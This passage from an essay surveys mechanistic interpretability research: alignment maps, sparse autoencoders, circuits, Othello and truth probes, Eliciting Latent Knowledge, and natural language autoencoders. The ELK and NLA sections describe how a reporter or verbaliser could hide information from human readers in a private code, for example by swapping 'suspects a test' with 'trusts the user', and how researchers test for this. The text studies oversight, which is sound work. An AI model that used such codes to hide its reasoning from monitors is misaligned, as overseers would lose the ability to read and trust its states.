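Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that every algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

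- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output would follow from some activation.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the swaps researchers make in practice, which use values produced by real inputs. It holds because each activation identifies the input that caused it. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to the right output. The map then performs the computation we meant to attribute to the network. A network can therefore pass the kind of test Putnam's critics wanted, which requires a system to respond correctly in situations that never arose, merely because we chose the map freely.

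The experiments went further than the theorem, because the alignment also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave language models from the open Pythia family sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. With a complicated alignment map, it matched even randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, in 100% of the tests.

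These alignments failed a stricter test, in which the researchers trained the map on some names and tested it on others. The failure suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. A map should therefore work on new material before we take it as evidence about a model. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn a map that passes this test.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear alignment maps, which rotate or reflect the space of activations. The theorem doesn't apply to these maps, so a good match is no longer guaranteed and is therefore informative. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, complicated maps gave nearly perfect matches throughout training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved at the task. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part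 of the task.

Restricting the maps also means assuming that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some of it in other ways. The restriction does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches by swapping neurons' activations directly, without any transformation.

### Do sparse autoencoders agree with each other?

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders rely on them to divide activations into features, though they don't have to propose an algorithm. If a model has one true set of features, we might expect autoencoders trained on the same activations to find it each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random numbers that training started from. They paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the directions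 that detect the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the directions that write them back into the activation. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In a small Pythia model, the figure was 42%. Across nine runs on that model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. An older autoencoder design was more consistent than the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active at a time.

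Many of the unshared features were not obviously noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other run had no close equivalent. A good description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's basic units. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a way to divide up the activations that is useful in practice.

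The size of the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, so the smaller one had been missing information.

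Larger autoencoders fill gaps left by smaller ones, but they also merge features, so we can't just keep increasing the size until nothing is missing. A small autoencoder might represent a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square". A larger one has room for a single "blue square" feature, and its training rewards using fewer features at a time. When Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features of a large one, it split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people, and words starting with a capital E. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

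Someone trying to identify a model's concepts would want to know whether it has a concept of Einstein or only combines more general ones. Researchers can't determine this from the size of the autoencoder, because they chose that size themselves.

More recent work makes the instability between runs look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, which is a much larger model with a larger set of features. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features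 tended to be about word fragments and punctuation rather than broader meanings.

The unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, we can describe positions on a map by distances north and east, or by distances north-east and north-west, and the two descriptions share no directions even though they cover the same map. Much of the difference between autoencoders may be of this kind. If so, the runs identify the same region as the one the model uses, but a researcher who names the individual directions will still get a different list from each run.

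### When different circuits do the same thing

Counting circuits can be misleading for a similar reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a text, as in the "Mrs Dalloway" example. The researchers automatically extracted 75 circuits, varying whether the words were common or rare. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections. The low overlap looks like evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

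But circuits for words of the *same* frequency shared only 38.5% of their connections, so most of the variation came from the extraction method. The researchers then added the connections found only in one frequency's circuits to the connections that all the circuits shared. These additions improved performance on words of other frequencies 81.4% to 97.0% as much as on words of the original frequency. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

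To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another. The tests found the difference in six models that used different components for the two rules. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed a very small effect or a difference in which features the components used.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats each circuit as a rival theory of the network. Some of the 85 circuits in the XOR network may likewise differ only in which redundant connections they include. But the reply doesn't address the different readings of a single circuit, or the two algorithms that both passed every interchange test. Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves conclude that a single extracted circuit doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism.

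A pragmatist might accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network, and Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable option. It works well for steering a model or correcting a particular error. But explanations that give the same predictions on every test may give different predictions on untested inputs. Two readings of the XOR network can safely differ on combinations that never occur, but nobody can identify such combinations in a language model by running it on every input. Unusual inputs may be the important ones for safety, and two auditors with equally good explanations could reach different conclusions about them.

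In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic that there is one right answer. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A faithful explanation must closely match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. This standard would favour a description of the XOR neuron with all three of its levels over one that reduced them to 0 and 1. But the explanation that best matches the activations is the complete list of weights, which no one can understand. They therefore also want explanations to compress what happens in the network, and people may disagree about which details to leave out.

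Whatever standard researchers adopt, they need evidence that fits it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts their questions into three levels: *association* (what tends to occur together), *intervention* (what happens when we change something), and *counterfactual* (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Probes provide evidence only about association, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even an intervention is hard to interpret without an assumption about how the network encodes its variables. If researchers state that assumption, others can at least check whether the result holds under a different one.

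### From rival mechanisms to rival meanings

One can accept all this and still doubt that it has much to do with Quine. The two algorithms for XOR are rival descriptions of a mechanism because they describe the network as computing different intermediate results. But two people can agree completely about an electronic gate's mechanism, down to every voltage, and still disagree about whether to call it AND or OR, because they interpret the voltages differently. Finding the one correct mechanism for a network would therefore not be enough to determine what its states mean.

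Different explanations of a network's mechanism sometimes imply different meanings for its states. If two analyses differ only in which redundant connections they include, as with the copying circuits, they can assign the same meaning to every state. If both find that a network computes "A and B" but locate the computation in different neurons, they differ on which state has that meaning, but not on whether the network represents it. Analyses conflict over what a particular state means when they give that state different roles and its role helps determine its meaning.

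The XOR neuron with three levels meets the first condition if the network uses it to detect matching inputs according to one analysis, and to detect that both inputs are 1 according to the other. If content depends on use or inferential role, the neuron also meets the second condition, so the analyses give different accounts of what it represents. On the simplest informational theory, it doesn't meet the second condition, because both analyses match the same inputs to each level.

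The same applies to a state that researchers have labelled "deception". Two analyses that differ only in which components pass the state along can both be consistent with the label. But suppose that on one analysis the model uses the state to track what the user falsely believes, and on the other it uses the state to track which character is speaking. Anyone who thinks a state's use helps determine what it represents would then need to establish the mechanism before trusting the label.

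## How do human categories enter the labels?

An experiment can only compare labels that people have thought of. Someone has to consider both what the user falsely believes and which character is speaking before researchers can test which of the two a state tracks. For the "altruistic" direction in Qwen, the experimenters chose the trait, the responses to compare and the model that scored them. Researchers who start from an unlabelled feature make similar choices later, when they decide which texts to inspect and which model will describe what the texts have in common.

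### Black and white, mine and yours

The Othello network is the best-documented case of a label that researchers later replaced. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of moves such as "F4". Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

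Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, misclassified at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. A more complex probe, itself a small network, misclassified as few as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

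A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. They classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
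| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference has a simple explanation. Write +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then

$$\text{colour} = \text{owner} \times \text{turn}$$

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores the owner, a probe for colour has to multiply two numbers, which a linear probe can't do. It can still recognise empty tiles. About 53% of tiles were empty in the original data, so a probe that recognised those and guessed every colour would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probe achieved. The small network could do the multiplication, so part of what it found was its own translation from one vocabulary into the other.

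Interventions worked about equally well with either vocabulary. After an edit meant to flip one disc, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the black/white probe and 0.10 with the mine/yours probe, compared with 2.72 without an edit. We should expect similar results because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

Nanda and colleagues say the episode illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game see colours, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The evidence corrected the projection, but only because someone thought of labelling the discs this way and researchers preferred the description that made the probe linear. Nanda and colleagues admit that this preference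 can depend on the observer. If a neuron stored the square of the distance between two planets, we could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the probe also supports the labels "mine" and "yours". Some components of the network attend only to every other move, and so to the moves of one player. But "mine" may still be too strong a label. Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by whether the move number was odd or even, which usually matches whose turn it is. The two stop matching when a player has no legal move and loses a turn, so positions after a skipped turn could show which one the network follows.

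### Truth and its rivals

A short program can work out the correct Othello board from the moves, but no similar program exists for truth in general, so researchers who want a truth probe have to collect sentences they already know to be true or false.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recount what happened to an early attempt by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Their probes classified over 80% of statements of common facts correctly, but the statements included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Four sentences show how this can happen:

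| Sentence | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

A probe trained on the first two rows can't distinguish truth from a match between city and country. To separate them, researchers subtract the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, once for affirmative sentences ($t_A$) and once for negated ones ($t_N$). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) then combines the results:

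$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N \qquad\qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The polarity direction $t_P$ also separates them, but it reverses when the sentence contains "not". Suppose the truth direction is $t_A$ = (1, 3) for affirmative sentences and $t_N$ = (1, −3) for negated ones, so that $t_G$ lies along the first axis and $t_P$ along the second. A probe that uses $t_A$ scores true affirmative sentences higher than false ones by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. But it scores true negated sentences lower than false ones by 8, since 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8.

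Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) reported that language models represent truth in a two-dimensional space of this kind. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this depends on the layer. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guesswork and 0 is backwards. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences was nearly perfect on those but scored about 0 on negated ones. The polarity direction dominated at layer 7, the two directions were about equally important at layer 12, which Bürger's team had examined, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers. The label "truth" was therefore wrong for the early layers, but it passed this test in the later ones.

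Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical conduct. Each probe worked on the other four kinds, but the probes failed, scoring about 0.55, on statements made after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as lies here because the user expected false ones. With statements labelled this way, a probe for plain truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for honesty near 1, so neither label fits the probes.

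A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so some direction fits the researchers' grouping, but the model may not use that direction. When the researchers steered the model along such general directions, its answers got slightly worse, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

The remaining alternatives to truth are properties that nearly always accompany it. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest "true and easily verifiable online" and "accepted by the scientific community", among others. Discredited science offers one test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied truth probes to claims that people once believed, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, these claims scored about 0.38 before the models were trained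 to play historical figures and 0.43 afterwards. The probe may respond partly to how often people have asserted something, though outdated science may simply be harder for the model to recognise as false than the false statements used to set the scale.

Poulis and colleagues, however, trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and at layer 25 it scored 0.96 on facts about cities. Hardly anyone has an opinion about most such sums before working them out, so this probe is unlikely to have learned the category "widely believed by experts". But it did much worse on sums with two or three operations.

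### Belief or acceptance

Even a direction that tracked truth perfectly would not show what attitude the model takes to the claims marked as true. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current probes can't show whether a model believes these claims or only accepts them. The distinction comes from Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). To accept a claim is to rely on it when deciding what to do in a particular situation, whether or not one believes it. For example, an engineer may believe that a bridge is sound but assume it isn't when planning a crowded parade.

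Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for a belief-like state: it should be accurate, fit coherently with other such states, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. The first relies on a form of charity, the assumption that a capable model is mostly right about settled facts. Friedman and Duede reply that an acceptance could meet the same standards, since it also influences output, can occur in many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. On their account, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Sentences labelled only "true" or "false" contain no variation in stakes, so a probe trained on them can't detect this difference.

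They don't design the missing experiment, but their criterion suggests one. Researchers could give a model a set of inspection reports and have it decide whether to open a bridge. They would vary the number of favourable reports and, separately, the number of people who would cross. They would also track an internal state that a probe had labelled "the bridge is sound":

| | More favourable reports | More people at risk |
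|---|---|---|
| The model's willingness to open the bridge | Rises | Falls |
| The state, if it is a belief | Strengthens | Stays the same |
| The state, if it is an acceptance | Usually strengthens | Weakens |

The first row is the same for a believer and an accepter, because someone who thinks a bridge is probably sound has good reason to be more careful with a crowd. As with Karl's tickets, the decisions alone don't reveal the attitude. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in varied contexts. Both the varied contexts and the internal measurement are essential here.

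The state might also weaken just because the prompt mentions deaths. Researchers could check this by raising the stakes in the other direction, for example by saying that closing the bridge would cut off a hospital. An acceptance should then strengthen, while a reaction to alarming words should be much the same as before. Researchers could then strengthen the state artificially. If it is a belief, the model should give a higher probability that the bridge is sound and also be more willing to open it.

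Two recent experiments come close to parts of this design. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on a historical character's replies. The model then took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers, but defended the character's outdated claims only 14% of the time when challenged. That low rate and the small change in the probe's scores suggest that the model was mostly playing a role. A different training method, based on a written description of the character's outlook, produced a model that defended such claims 62% of the time, though the probe's scores for them rose by only 0.12. It is therefore unclear how much the second model believed the claims, and the experiment didn't vary the stakes.

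Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how models respond to evidence. They gave a model either a full record of 64 coin tosses or just the totals, followed by 16 new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old belief was worth:

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is the old evidence's remaining influence on the model's estimate, and $S$ is the influence of the new evidence. For an ideal reasoner, the old evidence has four times the influence of the new, so $w$ is 16 × 4 = 64 for both the record and the totals. Across nine models, $w$ ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the totals. An experiment on the bridge would therefore have to present the inspections in several forms. Otherwise, researchers might classify a state as unresponsive to evidence when the model had only given little weight to evidence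 presented in one form.

A result in favour of belief would be easier to interpret than one in favour of acceptance. Friedman and Duede mention the view that a mind can hold *fragmented* beliefs, with different ones active in different situations. If that is true of models, a state that changes with the stakes might still be a belief.

### Labels written by models

Researchers can't design an experiment like this for each of the millions of features in a sparse autoencoder, so they have language models write the labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature to different degrees and ask a language model to describe the feature in 10 to 20 tokens. The model then predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers score the label by the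 accuracy of these predictions.

Some labels pass evaluation despite being far too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that an existing tool had labelled "third-person singular verbs". The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and other sentences written to match the label didn't activate it. Suppose a collection of texts contains 1,000 such verbs, of which 10 are "Hates" in a title. The label covers all 10 activations, so its *recall* is 100%, but only 10 of the 1,000 verbs it covers activate the feature, so its *precision* is 1%. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), common scoring methods depend disproportionately on recall, which rewards broad labels even when they are inaccurate.

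Human labellers also give different features the same short description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 82.1% of the features in a hand-labelled collection shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. In their notes, the labellers had recorded differences between features that shared a label, such as one being active in algebra and another in scientific writing, but they left these differences out of the labels.

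A label is also limited by the texts used to produce it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that what a representation appeared to mean changed with the dataset. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports a more controlled test using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the letters can change while the words stay the same. Features whose labels described a meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They also missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, and the labels did not indicate either problem.

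Karne found that the labels predict feature activity poorly outside English, but a particular miss has two possible explanations. If a feature labelled "food safety" doesn't activate on a Serbian text about food safety, its content may be narrower than the label, perhaps food safety as English texts discuss it. Or the label may be correct and the feature may have failed to detect its subject. This is the disjunction problem with a missing activation instead of an extra one, and more Serbian texts wouldn't resolve it without a theory of content.

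### Assumptions that rival labels share

An experiment can expose an assumption when two labels predict different results for an input researchers can construct. Negated sentences exposed an assumption behind the label "truth", and Cyrillic text exposed one behind labels based on English. But "black" and "mine" both depend on the assumption that the Othello network represents a board, so comparing them could not test it.

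*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who compared different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A network trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one sequence but not after another, although the same moves are legal after both. A network trained on random games was more consistent. Probes can therefore recover the board from a network that doesn't treat identical boards alike, so "the board" may be a category that the researchers use more than the network does.

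One response is to use fewer human categories. Cao and colleagues trained probes to recognise three kinds of illegal move, which they took from the rules of Othello. They also tried a detector that used no examples of illegal moves and measured only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. It gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with a sparse autoencoder. This is better than chance, but a high score only suggests that something unusual has happened, and a person still has to work out what it was.

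Some assumptions about truth may be impossible to test with any labelled dataset. Sums can separate "true" from "widely believed", but they can't separate it from "would be accepted by someone who checked", because researchers label a sum as true only after they or a computer have checked it. The two could differ for claims that nobody can check, but researchers have no labels to train on for those claims.

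Tests of coherence don't need labels. For example, a model's probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, even though nobody knows which is true. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that too many properties other than truth pass such tests, including "believed by most Westerners" and "true at some other possible world". A probe that tracked what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also pass.

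## Can a trained translator from activations to English be trusted?

Researchers can train a probe only on claims that someone has checked, but they often want to know what a model represents about things nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the diamond's owners to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a plan would let a robber take the diamond and leave the camera falsely showing it on its pedestal. The predictor would have to account for the tampering to forecast that picture, but the owners would see only the picture.

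The owners could train a *reporter* to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would have to train it on cases simple enough for people to answer reliably, and two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A *direct translator* answers by translating the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. A *human simulator* answers by predicting what a person watching the video would believe.

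| | The robber takes the diamond in plain view | The robber takes it and fakes the video |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | An empty pedestal | The diamond on its pedestal |
| The direct translator's answer | No | No |
| The human simulator's answer | No | Yes |
| Can people label the case correctly? | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last column, which the training data can't include, so they have the same loss. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator will have the lower loss, because it copies their mistakes.

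This is a case of underdetermination, since the diamond is either on the pedestal or not. But direct translation also requires the predictor's categories to correspond to ours in some way. They do in one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, where the predictor represents what is at each point in space and a simple rule converts this into "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". If no such rule existed, the predictor's states might have several equally good translations, and Quine's question would arise again.

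The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest that drew 197 proposals. One popular approach was to reward the reporter when a second model could accurately guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The organisers objected that the reporter could pass information to the second model through its phrasing, without changing what the answers meant to a person. They also objected that it could use its answers to questions people can't check as a code, and these may include whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

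### A round trip through English

Anthropic's researchers built something very similar four years later. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models that turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the process, which works like this:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
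2. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the same model, receives a prompt in which this activation takes the place of a word. It writes four or five short snippets describing the activation.
3. The *reconstructor*, another copy that stops at the chosen layer, reads only the snippets and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The researchers compare the new list with the original.

If $h$ is the original activation and $z$ is the text that the verbaliser writes, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

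$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)$$

For example, if the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The researchers report their results as the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.4, a loss of 0.08 would mean the NLA explained 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8 of the variance.

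This training can't start with two plain copies of the model, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the pair typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

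The researchers then trained both models, without summaries, to convert activations into descriptions and back. The reconstructor learned to bring its output closer to the original activation. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made the ones that led to good reconstructions more likely. This raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

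### The same score in code

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean. Let $c$ be any reversible code for texts, such as one that swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. We can have the verbaliser apply the code to whatever it writes, and have the reconstructor undo the code before it reads:

$$AV'(h) = c\big(AV(h)\big) \qquad\qquad AR'(z) = AR\big(c^{-1}(z)\big)$$

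The reconstruction stays the same, because

$$AR'\big(AV'(h)\big) = AR\big(c^{-1}(c(AV(h)))\big) = AR\big(AV(h)\big)$$

An activation that used to produce "plans to end the line with *rabbit*" now produces "plans to end the line with *mouse*". The English is equally good and the loss is exactly the same. As with Quine's proxy functions, we have changed what the words stand for without changing anything the test measures. A code that swapped "suspects a test" with "trusts the user" would also leave the loss unchanged, and would be much harder for a reader to notice.

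Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

The warm start is one of two things that tie the text to English. The other is a penalty on the verbaliser for departing from the way it wrote just after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbaliser's training maximises

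$$-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(AV(\cdot \mid h)\,\big\Vert\, AV_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $AV_0$ is the verbaliser just after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose that for some activation $AV_0$ would write "rabbit" next with probability 0.9 and "mouse" with probability 0.01. A verbaliser with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. One that uses the code has these two probabilities reversed, and its divergence at that word is

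$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.9} \approx 4.0$$

The coded pair reconstructs activations just as well, but its unusual word choices are penalized, so training should favor the uncoded pair.

### Is the penalty a form of charity?

Like the principle of charity, the KL penalty chooses among readings that fit the evidence equally well by favouring what a sensible interpreter would expect. The expectations here come from Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage, and they admit that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The warm start therefore assumes that the model under study represents roughly what Claude would expect it to. This is like Grandy's principle of humanity, except that Claude takes the place of the human interpreter.

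However, the KL penalty applies to wording, whereas Davidson's charity applied to beliefs. The penalty can't distinguish a true description of an activation from a false one if the verbaliser was equally likely to write either after the warm start. Nor does a low penalty make a description correct. Lewis could argue that having beliefs requires some degree of rationality by definition, but nobody thinks that an activation's content consists in what Claude Opus 4.5 would have written about the passage. The penalty is closer to the practical rules that Quine allowed his linguist, and following those rules is no evidence that a translation is right.

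If the summaries had been systematically wrong, the same penalty would have held the verbaliser to the wrong descriptions, so evidence that an NLA can be trusted has to come from tests of the text it produces.

### Looking for a private code

One such test is to reword or reorder the text and check whether the reconstructor can still use it. If the verbaliser encoded hidden information in its choice of synonyms or the order of its snippets, these changes would destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and each change reduced the variance explained only slightly. The drop didn't grow over training, as it might have if a code were developing. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result in an NLA for an open Qwen model. Having another model rewrite a description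 damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting the description of a different activation.

These results are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. They are weaker evidence against a code that changes meanings consistently, because a paraphrase of a sentence about a mouse is still about a mouse. If the reconstructor had learned to treat mice as rabbits, it might do so in French too. We can detect such a code by reading the input when the description is about the input, but not when the description is about what the model suspects or intends.

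A test on a poem closes part of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and replaced related words such as "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction from rabbit to mouse. When they added enough of this direction to Claude's activation at the end of the first line, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

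A code that consistently swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" would fail this test. If Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit", the coded verbaliser would write "mouse", and researchers would edit this to "rabbit". The coded reconstructor would decode this as "mouse", so Claude would switch to "mouse" instead of the word the researchers wrote. The test can detect the code because Claude writes its poem in ordinary English, which the code doesn't affect. However, the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

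Codes do develop in some NLAs. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, built from templates so that the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. The new reconstructor relied much less on the false wording but still used the true claims, so the false wording was a private convention between the original pair. The verbalisers were first trained on correct descriptions, so a good warm start is not enough to prevent a code. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test than paraphrasing, because a new reconstructor doesn't share the old one's conventions, even those that depend on meaning rather than exact wording.

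### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Even without a code, NLA verbalisers make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found stayed roughly flat throughout training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and repetition.

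Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that we should expect such errors, because a description can pick out an activation without being true of it. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the remark about apologetic words alone. If we replaced the claim about softening bad news with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of which claim was true.

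Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a claim's truth affects the reconstruction. They found that deleting a true claim about the input damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a reconstructor that responded to how close a claim is to the subject would produce the same results, since true claims are usually the closest.

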